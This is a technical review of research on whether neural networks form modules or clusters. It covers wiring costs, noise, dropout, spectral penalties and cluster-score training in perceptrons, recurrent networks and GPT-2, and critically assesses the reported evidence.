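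In their experiments, networks of 1,000 hidden neurons trained with dropout ended up with incoming weights that pointed in a few shared directions. This did not happen in the same networks trained without dropout, or in networks trained on batches of two examples, so random noise in training is not enough to produce the effect. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also had fewer distinct neurons with dropout.

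Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy without clustering, as information that several neurons each carry separately. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two simple logic tasks, and dropout significantly increased redundancy on both. *RED* (2021) compresses networks by merging redundant neurons. On average, it could remove considerably more of a ResNet-56 when the last layer had been trained with dropout, though the amount varied a lot between runs.

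*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already described this effect, though Lange and colleagues believed that nobody had. It argued that a network that memorises its training data could become robust to dropout by copying information to other neurons, making only enough copies for the dropout rate used in training. Consistent with this, networks trained with dropout on random labels tolerated ablation up to about that rate and then failed much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

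Redundancy is the best explanation for dropout's effect on Q, but it probably doesn't explain all the clustering. Exact copies that share their outgoing weights equally should usually end up in the same cluster on all eight measures. They would therefore make the two families of measures agree, but the families mostly disagree. Lange and colleagues did not merge the near-copies in each trained network and recompute Q, which would show how much clustering is left.

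They also suggested that redundancy might explain why dropout lowers the n-cut of weight graphs. Copying neurons can make the comparison with shuffled weights misleading, although it does not by itself lower the n-cut. The four-neuron graph with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 could not pass a shuffle test. Copying each of its neurons once gives the eight-neuron graph, which has the same n-cut but passes easily because shuffling breaks up the copies. This example also copies the inputs, which dropout cannot do, though neighbouring pixels in an image are often nearly copies already.

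## Networks trained with wiring costs or noise

In the networks described so far, any clusters were a by-product of ordinary training. Animal brains are more plainly modular, and one explanation is that building and running nerve connections takes a lot of resources. Placing neurons that communicate a lot close together keeps the wiring short, and may lead to modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) by evolving tiny networks. Modules evolved when selection favoured low wiring costs as well as good performance. Later researchers have asked whether gradient descent also produces modules under such pressures when their locations aren't specified in advance.

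### A price on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, added a wiring cost to gradient descent and called the method brain-inspired modular training. In an ordinary network, the order of the neurons in a layer has no effect on anything, so training has no reason to keep connected neurons together. The method gives each neuron a position. It spaces the neurons of a layer evenly along a line of length A and puts neighbouring layers a distance y apart. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus y. Training then minimises

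loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of d|w| over all weights + sum of y|b| over all biases)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is 0, all connections between neighbouring layers have the same length, and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection across the full width costs about 21 times as much as a straight one of the same weight.

Gradient descent changes weights but can't move neurons, so it can leave useful connections needlessly long. Every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and tries swapping their positions with other neurons in that layer. It keeps the swap that lowers the wiring cost most. Neurons keep their connections when they move, so a swap changes neither the network's output nor its weight graph. It can raise Q only indirectly, by changing which connections are penalized most in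 later training.

One of the tests was a task with two unrelated parts. The network received four numbers between −1 and 1 and had to compute

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

Training lasted 20,000 steps, and λ was 0.001 for the first and last 5,000 steps and 0.01 in between. The network began fully connected and ended as two parallel modules, one using only x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃.

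The table gives Q for this task and seven others, averaged over five runs.

| Task | No penalty | L1 penalty | Wiring cost and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| One formula with an intermediate step | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Separating two crescents of points | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
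| Combining permutations of four objects | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Linear regression in a small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

The wiring cost gives the highest Q on every task, but on the two unrelated formulas the L1 penalty alone produces about four fifths of the rise. Sparsity can raise Q, and the table has no comparison with shuffled weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gain comes from better-placed connections rather than from having fewer of them. On MNIST and in the transformer, Q stays below Newman and Girvan's range for strong communities.

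The method lowered accuracy on MNIST slightly, from 98.5% to 98.2%. It raised the error on the formula with an intermediate step about tenfold, though from a very low level.

The addition task shows that visible modules can still depend heavily on one another. The trained network had three parallel modules and answered every problem correctly, but removing one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which was removed. Liu and colleagues compared the modules to a majority vote that corrects errors, but a vote among three reliable modules should still work with one removed. It is more likely that each module supplies something the others lack.

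When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights for this task, the modules mostly stayed in place, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output changed considerably.

### Function and location in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, hidden neurons also send signals to one another from one time step to the next. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. They used a wiring cost while training the network to perform 20 cognitive tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The tasks are built from a common set of subtasks, so a group of neurons that performs one subtask can serve several tasks.

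The researchers clustered the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. About 100 neurons were active enough to matter. They then used two measures to test whether neurons with similar functions were close together on the grid. The first was the share of neurons with no member of their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours, and the second was the average spatial size of the functional clusters. Low values on both mean that neurons with similar functions are close together.

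For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. Networks trained with the wiring cost had significantly lower values than the shuffles. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty looked like random arrangements, as expected, because location has no effect on training in those networks. The wiring cost therefore ties functional clusters to particular locations, but it isn't needed to create them, since recurrent networks trained without it on such tasks were already known to form them.

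The spatial clustering also appeared with 84 harder tasks. This was a useful check because a network can solve the original 20 without any communication between hidden neurons, using only each neuron's connection to itself. However, neither spatial measure can show whether a cluster could do its job if the others were switched off.

### Modules in policies that navigate

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful actions. They added a wiring cost to the policy network, which chooses the actions, in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two. In the others, one flat and one three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

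Their penalty grows roughly as log(1 + d|w|), where d is a connection's length and w is its weight, instead of in proportion to d|w|. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With d = 1, the logarithmic penalty is about 1.39 for the two weights together and 1.10 for the single one, so it more strongly favors concentrating weight in a few connections. After training with the penalty and neuron swaps, the researchers removed the smallest weights and least connected neurons, then trained the network further without the penalty.

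As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into modules for different axes of movement. One module used horizontal coordinates to choose between left and right, and another used vertical coordinates to choose between up and down. A third formed in the three-dimensional world. With a strong enough penalty, the modules became completely separate in both obstacle worlds, though success rates fell moderately. In the key world, however, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key at every penalty strength. This makes sense because the agent must know its target to choose a direction on either axis.

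The standard Louvain algorithm often divided these networks badly. Each input feeds many neurons, and edges join only adjacent layers, so the algorithm tended to cut modules into pieces that spanned too few layers. Soligo and colleagues changed the procedure as follows:

1. Cluster the weight graph without its inputs, then assign each input to the cluster with which it has the strongest connections.
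2. Do the same for an activation graph based on correlations between neurons.
3. Merge adjacent clusters of the weight graph as long as this raises the sum of two scores.

The first score, isolation, is the fraction of the weight on a module's connections that lies inside the module, averaged over modules. The second measures agreement between the weight clusters and the activation clusters. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average. These gains are weak evidence that the merged modules are better, because the procedure selects merges to raise these scores, and merging connected clusters turns external connections into internal ones. The clean division by axis is more convincing evidence. Soligo and colleagues also tested what the modules did by altering their weights before running the policy.

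### Noise that grows with activity

A wiring cost needs positions for the neurons. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, instead added random noise to each hidden neuron's activation during training. For a neuron with activation h, the variance of the noise was

σ²|h|^α

Most of the experiments use σ = 0.1. At this setting, an activation of 4 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the exponent α is 0, 0.2 when α is 1, and 0.4 when α is 2. An exponent of 0 gives the same noise at every level of activity. An exponent of 1 resembles the firing of many biological neurons, whose variance grows in proportion to their average rate.

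The task was to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. It could keep the four inputs separate throughout, or mix them in the early layers and undo the mixing later. Both kinds of solution fit the data, but far more solutions mix the inputs than keep them separate.

To count modules, the researchers compared the neurons in a layer by their incoming weights, ignoring signs. Similarity ranges from 0 for two neurons with no inputs in common to 1 for two that receive the same inputs in the same proportions. The number of modules is the number of eigenvalues near 0 in the normalised Laplacian of this similarity graph. For example, if every neuron in the first hidden layer receives only one of the four inputs, the layer has four eigenvalues of 0 and 28 of 1, and the large gap after the fourth indicates four modules. This method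 groups neurons by shared sources, like the upstream measures of Lange and colleagues.

Four clear modules appeared with exponents of 1 and 2 but not with 0. The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer, where the noise adds an expected error of

σ² × (sum of w²|h|^α over all outgoing weights w)

When α is 0, the expression reduces to an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Rotations that mix the neurons leave this penalty unchanged, so it does not favor keeping the inputs separate. When α is higher, the penalty also depends on the activations, and mixing makes it large in a nonlinear network. A network that mixes inputs has to cancel the irrelevant ones later, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

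Using this calculation, Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a fixed penalty, the sum of w²h² over all layers, and again obtained modules. For a single output, this penalty has the same form as the one Zhang and Xu derived for dropout in the last hidden layer. Dropout is noise of this kind, because switching off a neuron with activation h changes its signal by h. In the same four-function task, dropping 5% of activations also produced modular connections. Besides the copying of neurons, this suggests a second reason why dropout lowered the n-cuts of pruned image classifiers. The explanation is speculative for MNIST, because recognizing a digit doesn't divide into four unrelated problems.

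Several changes weakened or prevented the modules:

- A linear network trained to copy its four inputs stayed mixed even with an exponent of 2. An exponent of 1 did produce modules in a linear network when only one input was active at a time.
- With the fixed penalty, neurons whose output levels off for large inputs formed less modular connections than rectifiers.
- An L2 penalty left the network mixed. An L1 penalty made it sparse, but the number of modules became hard to measure.
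- Too few training examples prevented modules from forming, and the number required grew exponentially with the number of unrelated functions.

The last condition is needed because the network can only find that an input has no effect on an output from examples that lie close together in all the inputs at once. If one function needs about m examples, D unrelated functions need on the order of D × mᴰ. A learner that knew the division beforehand would need only about m, since it could treat every function as a separate small problem. The penalty therefore favours the modular solution, but the network still needs many examples to find it.

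The fixed penalty also worked when the task required some mixing, and the network mixed signals only where necessary. In one version, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before computing the functions, and it formed three modules in the first layer and four in the later ones. In another, it had to combine two results at the end, and it kept four modules until the last layer.

Networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise than networks trained with an L2 penalty, but only with enough training data. This advantage and the modules appeared at about the same amount of data. That supports the idea that the modules contribute to robustness, though the penalty was designed to reduce noise errors, so it may also improve robustness directly.

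In the generalisation tests, the researchers built the modules into the networks by hand. The networks had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. On inputs with opposite signs, the modular network was almost as accurate as on its training region, while fully connected networks were much worse. In about two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned another function that fitted the training region and failed outside it. These tests show that hand-built modules can help a network generalise when the function has the right structure, but not that modules produced by noise have the same benefit.

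### Groups trained to be independent

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, penalised dependence between groups of neurons directly. Before training, they divided the hidden neurons of recurrent networks into two equal groups, without assigning a job to either. A separate network estimated the mutual information between the groups, which is how much knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. The recurrent network learned its task while keeping this estimate low.

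The first task was to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by its own input pulses. All 20 networks learned it, with or without the penalty. The table gives Q for the two predefined groups, where Q can be at most 0.5. A second task was to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together.

| Task and training | Q from activity | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory, penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
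| Two-bit memory, no penalty | −0.016 | – |
| Signal separation, penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation, penalty but no L2 | 0.380 | 0.013 |

The activity divided earlier in training and much more clearly than the connections did. In the signal-separation networks, the connections showed little division unless training also included an L2 penalty. Two groups can therefore behave almost independently while many connections still run between them, and a weight graph alone would barely show this division.

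Independent activity also does not guarantee that both groups are useful. In half of the memory runs, Q computed from the weights stayed below 0.1. In a representative failed run, one group handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and produced little but noise. Noise shares almost no information with the working group's activity, so the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the task. Tomoda and colleagues nevertheless describe the functional differentiation as consistent across runs, which does not fit the failed ones.

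### Separate wiring without separate jobs

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* describes the opposite case. The wiring of its two-digit recurrent networks is clearly modular, but the modules' functions are not clearly separated. The modules needed to exchange only whether their digits were odd or even.

In an earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used larger modules and gave precise thresholds. They connected two modules of 100 neurons each, with 10,000 possible links in each direction. They measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining a small output layer to read each digit from each module, by learning which weights were needed to recognise each digit, and by checking how much each module's activity changed when only one digit changed.

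The first and third measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links were present, which corresponds to a Q above 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). The weight-based measure rose sooner, but not substantially until fewer than about 11% of the links were present and Q passed 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the links present, the modules could show little or no specialisation. Hundreds of links can evidently carry much more than the single bit the task requires.

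The task and the network's resources mattered as much as the wiring. In the 2025 experiments, Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits matched. Specialisation disappeared when the digits matched often, because one digit was then a good predictor of the other. Specialisation was stronger when the modules received letters drawn from separate sets. Small modules also specialised more, particularly when both received both images. In that design, they divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits alone.

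Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. With many links between modules, it fell as soon as they began to communicate. If the images were noisy, it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth exchanging. A single ablation score can therefore fail to show that a module begins with one job and later shares another.

These results don't contradict the wiring-cost experiments, because the divisions arose differently. Béna and Goodman fixed the modules before training, whereas the wiring cost let the task influence which connections survived. In the network that computed two unrelated formulas, the connections also establish that the two parts function separately, since an output can't depend on an input that has no path to it. This inference is only valid when the separation is complete. The digit experiments show how quickly it fails once some links remain,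 which is a good reason to distrust the intermediate values of Q that the wiring cost produced on harder tasks.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* also points out that the wiring-cost experiments needed an extra technique besides the cost, which in brain-inspired modular training was swapping neurons. It is therefore still unclear whether connection costs are enough on their own to produce modules, which is the simplest form of the biological hypothesis.

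### Attempts at larger tasks

Most of the clear divisions came from tasks that the researchers had made separable, with unrelated formulas, independent memory bits, or movements along different axes. The networks were also small. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on an ordinary processor in at most two hours and were unsure whether the method would work at larger scales. The 84 cognitive tasks in *Growing Brains* were harder, but they too were assembled from shared parts.

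Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained networks on ordinary photographs using competition between groups of neurons, rather than wiring costs, noise or penalties on a clustering score. They divided layers of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 groups and let only the most active group respond to each image. A training penalty encouraged a decisive choice of group for each image and balanced use of the groups across images. On 100 classes from ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that from ordinary training. The network sent related classes, such as different dogs, to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, although the penalty did not use the class labels.

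The images were more realistic than MNIST digits, but the network was small, with three convolutional layers, and the researchers chose the number of groups. The modules also came from selecting neurons for each image rather than from separating the weights. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the groups active during training, the groups still specialized in different classes, but they depended on one another and performed poorly when used alone.

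## Networks trained directly for clusterability

Wiring costs and noise lead to modules indirectly, by penalising something other than poor clustering. Training can instead reward a good clustering score directly. High scores are then unsurprising, so it matters more how much accuracy the network loses and whether its clusters perform separate functions.

### Penalising eigenvalues

Training a network to lower its n-cut directly is awkward because the n-cut depends on the division k-means finds, which can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the lowest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights.

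A result known as Cheeger's inequality extends the link between zero eigenvalues and unconnected pieces to graphs that are nearly in two pieces. Consider every group of nodes that has at most half of the graph's volume, and let h be the smallest share of edge weight that any such group sends outside. If λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue, then

λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂)

For example, an eigenvalue of 0.02 guarantees that some group has at most 20% of its edge weight leading outside the group. A 2014 theorem gives a similar guarantee for k groups when the k-th eigenvalue is low, but the guarantee becomes looser as k grows.

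Gradient descent also requires the rate at which an eigenvalue λ changes with each weight. The group used a symmetric version of the normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of L by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees and has the same eigenvalues. Let u be the eigenvector for λ, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. The rate of change of λ with respect to the entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ. Together, these rates form the outer product of u with itself.

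Changing one edge alters several entries, because it also changes the degrees of the nodes at its ends. Write dᵢ for the degree of node i, and vᵢ for uᵢ/√dᵢ. Adding up all the effects gives the rate at which λ changes with the edge between i and j:

(vᵢ − vⱼ)² − λ(vᵢ² + vⱼ²)

The rate is positive when the two nodes have very different values, so the penalty weakens the edge, and negative when they have the same value, so the penalty strengthens it. In the four-neuron graph with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rate for λ₂ is 0.9 for an edge between the modules and −0.1 for an edge inside one, so the penalty would work mainly by removing connections between modules.

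To block the rescaling trick, the group scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias after every training step so that their squares summed to 2, and scaled its outgoing weights by the inverse factor.

Computing the eigenvalues was slow, mostly because of a coding problem that the group noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore tested the penalty on small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training error with a weight of 0.1. Each row of the table shows the average of ten networks, and the n-cuts are again calculated for twelve clusters.

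| Perceptrons | N-cut after training | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalised, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalised, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60 and the shuffled copies' n-cut by 1.12, so about 70% of the improvement came from a change in the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. Before pruning, the penalised networks had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies on average, so the paper's statement that the penalty improved relative clusterability is true only after pruning.

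Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. There was no loss before pruning, but the error rate in the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half.

The penalty also doesn't favor any particular kind of division. A weak connection between the early and late layers lowers the eigenvalues just as well as modules that run side by side, and the n-cuts don't distinguish the two.

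### Clustered starting weights

The group's second method changes only the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one connection in ten joins neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1), but 46% of the weight between hidden layers is between neurons with the same tag, up from 10%. They then trained the network as usual.

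| Network | N-cut after training | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron, unpruned | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST perceptron, pruned | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST perceptron, pruned | 6.27 | 9.07 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST convolutional, unpruned | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST convolutional, pruned | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST convolutional, pruned | 10.36 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |

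The pruned MNIST perceptrons have by far the largest gap below their shuffled versions of any image classifiers the group trained. Their accuracy is 98.3%, almost the same as with ordinary starting weights.

However, it is doubtful that training formed these clusters. The shuffle test can't distinguish learned clusters from initial ones, because shuffling destroys both. Pruning could also amplify the initial clusters without any learning. If one pruned the untrained network to a tenth of its connections, more than 70% of the surviving connections between hidden layers would join neurons with the same tag, because the weights between such neurons start out almost eight times as large as the others.

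A better control would be to prune untrained networks with the same starting weights. One could also shuffle the weights within tags and between tags separately, which would preserve the initial clusters, so the comparison would isolate what training added. The results show that a perceptron can learn MNIST without losing the clusters it started with, but not that the clusters perform different functions. The modules in Béna and Goodman's networks were much more separate and still shared functions.

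The group concluded that they had failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks. The unpruned networks were still slightly more clusterable than their shuffles, but the pruned ones were not, and none of the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. However, the group also biased the starting weights less in these networks, multiplying those between tags by 0.8 instead of 0.6, which puts only 28% of the weight within tags. The failure may therefore be due less to convolution than to the starting weights.

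### A score for single weight matrices

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, rewarded clustering within single weight matrices. The paper is an earlier version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which found ordinary networks only slightly more clustered than chance. Both use the score

C = (sum of w² over connections inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections)

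A weight matrix connects neurons on an input side to neurons on an output side, and a clustering has to group both. The algorithm starts from a table with one row per input neuron and one column per output neuron. Its entries are either the weights or a measure of how similarly training updates them. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Divide every entry by the square root of its row total times its column total.
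2. Compute the k leading pairs of singular vectors, which take the place of eigenvectors when the rows and columns stand for different things.
3. Use one vector from each pair as coordinates for the input neurons and the other as coordinates for the output neurons, and group each side with k-means.

To raise C, the researchers subtracted λC from the training error, with λ set to 40 in the main results. At first they clustered the network before applying this reward, but they found that well-chosen clusters gave no lasting advantage. They then imposed the clusters themselves by cutting each side of the matrix into equal blocks and letting training fit the weights to the blocks.

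Differentiating C shows that the reward shrinks each weight between clusters in proportion to its size, as an L2 penalty would, and enlarges the weights inside clusters. Such a penalty seldom makes a weight exactly zero, so training can leave many small connections between clusters.

Squaring the weights makes those connections look negligible. In the four-neuron graph, 10% of the absolute weight runs between the modules, but C is 1.62/1.64, or 0.99. The difference grows with the number of clusters, as the scores for the language model Pythia-70m show. The last column is an estimate that assumes the weights inside and between clusters differ only in scale.

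| Clusters (k) | C by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after two epochs | Absolute weight between clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

With eight clusters, C can therefore be 0.946 even when almost two fifths of the absolute weight runs between clusters. Squaring the weights is still reasonable if the signals from different neurons are unrelated, because their variances then add. If many small signals push in the same direction, the share of absolute weight between clusters better indicates how much the clusters affect one another.

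Three of the five scores before fine-tuning are slightly below chance, which should not happen if the algorithm found even weak clusters. One possible reason is that the algorithm groups the inputs and outputs separately, so the first group of inputs may not be the one most strongly connected to the first group of outputs. Another is that the scores were computed on the arbitrary blocks used for training. In either case, the scores are poor evidence that Pythia had no better clusters.

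Rescaling neurons can also raise the score without changing the network's function, a loophole that Filan and colleagues closed. Suppose half of a layer's rectifier neurons take all their input from their own cluster, while the other half take it equally from two clusters. If both halves have equally large incoming weights, C is 0.75. Dividing the second half's incoming weights and biases by 10 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 10 raises C to 0.995. This works when training rewards C in only one matrix, because it then doesn't penalize the larger outgoing weights. Golechha and colleagues describe no correction for it.

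### How much clustering the models tolerated

The reward easily produced high scores in small networks. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had already reported a score of 0.99 with four clusters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Its formula used the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights could cancel. The 2025 paper corrected this, but it reports the same two-cluster score as the 2024 paper, 0.6, for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network.

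In the 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network solved the task completely while every component reached a C of about 1. Networks are known to solve this task by representing numbers as waves of several frequencies, and the frequencies in the clustered network's embeddings looked much like those in ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that it had learned the same algorithm, which would mean that clustering rearranged the computation without changing the method. Whether each cluster handled a separate set of frequencies can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

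GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, was harder to separate. Each layer has an MLP, in which an input matrix feeds a wide layer of hidden neurons and an output matrix leads out of it. The researchers trained each matrix separately, until C stopped rising or the model's performance began to fall. The level of C a matrix could reach without hurting performance varied from layer to layer and was higher for the input matrix than for the output matrix in every layer except the first. Because they tested the matrices one at a time, these limits don't show how much clustering the whole model could have at once without performing worse. In another run, they raised C in all the MLP input matrices together while fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia text.

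### One cluster on, one cluster off

Golechha and colleagues used two kinds of ablation to find out what the clusters did. They set the activations of all but one cluster to zero to test whether that cluster was sufficient, and switched off only that cluster to test whether it was necessary.

In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters seemed to specialise in particular classes. One was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. A third recognised ships by itself and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The researchers suggested this might be because all three have a pointed front.

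These results are weaker than they look. High accuracy on one class does not prove that a cluster can recognise it, because a damaged network that answers "truck" for every picture has perfect accuracy on trucks. One would need to know how often the cluster labels other pictures as trucks. The intact network's accuracy of over 95% on every class almost certainly refers to its training images, because it had only one convolutional layer and even the much deeper VGGs that Filan and colleagues trained reached only about 90% on new images. Most importantly, these tests need a comparison with equal blocks of neurons in an ordinary network, because those blocks may also favour some classes.

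For GPT-2, the researchers compared a clustered model with an ordinary one fine-tuned on the same text. They took 1,000 predictions that the intact model got right and tested them with only one of four clusters switched on at a time. For about 30% of the ordinary model's predictions, no single cluster was enough to produce the correct answer, compared with about 1% for the clustered model.

According to the main text, this is a sign that the clustered model needs only one or two clusters for most predictions. But the paper's appendix says that the researchers counted how many clusters failed when left on alone. Clustering made a count of one more common, which means that any of the other three clusters could produce the right answer with the other clusters off. This is redundancy, almost the opposite of specialisation, and it has two possible explanations. The clusters may be interchangeable,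 or the predictions may depend mostly on the rest of the model. Switching off all four clusters at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, the July 2025 revision, extended the experiments to Gemma, a Google language model. It concluded that clustered models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones but have smaller circuits.

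### Smaller circuits

A circuit here is the set of weights that a network needs for one class. The researchers found each circuit by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference to that class, and measured its size as the share of the network's weights that remained. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits were larger than the clustered network's for all ten classes, by 33% to 90% and by 61% on average. On MNIST, they were larger by 8% to 68%, and by about 38% on average.

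The difference is consistent, but it partly follows from the training reward. With four clusters, the reward pushes three quarters of a matrix's weights towards zero, so there are fewer useful connections for a circuit to include. An L1 penalty or ordinary pruning might also shrink the circuits without creating any clusters. Attributing the difference to the clusters would require comparing equally sparse networks with and without clusters.

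The February 2025 version adds a mathematical argument that clustering makes a network simpler. A rectifier network divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and behaves linearly within each region. Golechha and colleagues add up the number of patterns each cluster can have, which gives a far smaller total than for an undivided layer. But the numbers for independent clusters should be multiplied, because each pattern in one cluster can occur with any pattern in another. Two clusters of two neurons have four patterns each and 16 together, the same as four undivided neurons. So although each cluster is simpler to study by itself, the function of the whole layer need not be simpler.

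### From "aids interpretability" to a study of clusters

Successive versions of this work became more cautious. The abstract of the September 2024 preprint reported clusters that learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. For a NeurIPS workshop that year, Golechha and co-authors went further and described the method as a promising way to make networks easier to interpret "and thereby control". The February 2025 version kept the claim about circuits, and its title still included the words "aids Interpretability".

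The July 2025 title no longer mentions interpretability, and the abstract keeps only the claim that circuits become smaller. A day after posting that version, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 preprint. The longer paper already included most of the preprint's content, so the withdrawal does not necessarily mean that they found an error. Still, anyone who cites the earlier titles for the claim that clusters specialise is relying on a conclusion that the researchers have since dropped.

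### Separate weights and mixed computation

A high C need not lead to specialisation, because the score describes a single matrix and a network can mix the clusters before or after it. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered matrix joins two layers of 64 neurons. The clusters are separate only for this step of the computation, since every neuron in the first of these layers can draw on the whole image and every output can draw on the whole second layer.

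Even if every matrix is clustered, the network splits into separate modules only if the clusters match from one matrix to the next. Suppose a network has inputs a, b, c and d. Hidden neurons 1 and 2 read only a and b, while hidden neurons 3 and 4 read only c and d. Two of the outputs read hidden neurons 1 and 3, and the other two read hidden neurons 2 and 4. Both matrices have a C of 1 for two clusters, yet every output depends on every input. Using the same clusters throughout would prevent this, but a fully separated network could not perform tasks in which every answer depends on all of the inputs.

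In a transformer, the clusters mix through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word that every layer reads from and adds to. When Golechha and colleagues raised C in all of GPT-2's MLP input matrices at once, they separated the connections that read from the stream but not those that write to it, so each cluster could still write to the parts that other clusters read in the next layer. Giving the output matrices the same clusters would prevent this, but GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, could still read from one cluster's part of the stream and write to another's.

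## Attention heads and weight matrices clustered in language models

GPT-2 and most other current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The heads and MLPs all read from and add to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token (768 in GPT-2 Small).

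### A channel that every part shares

Each attention head adds its output to a running total, which every later component receives mixed with the output of everything else. In GPT-2 Small, 9,504 pairs of heads could communicate this way. No weight directly joins the two heads in a pair, unlike neurons in neighbouring layers of a perceptron.

Multiplying the earlier head's write matrix by the later head's read matrix gives an estimate of the connection between the two heads. The product is large when the later head reads from the same directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced scores based on such products and applied them to a few heads in small models.

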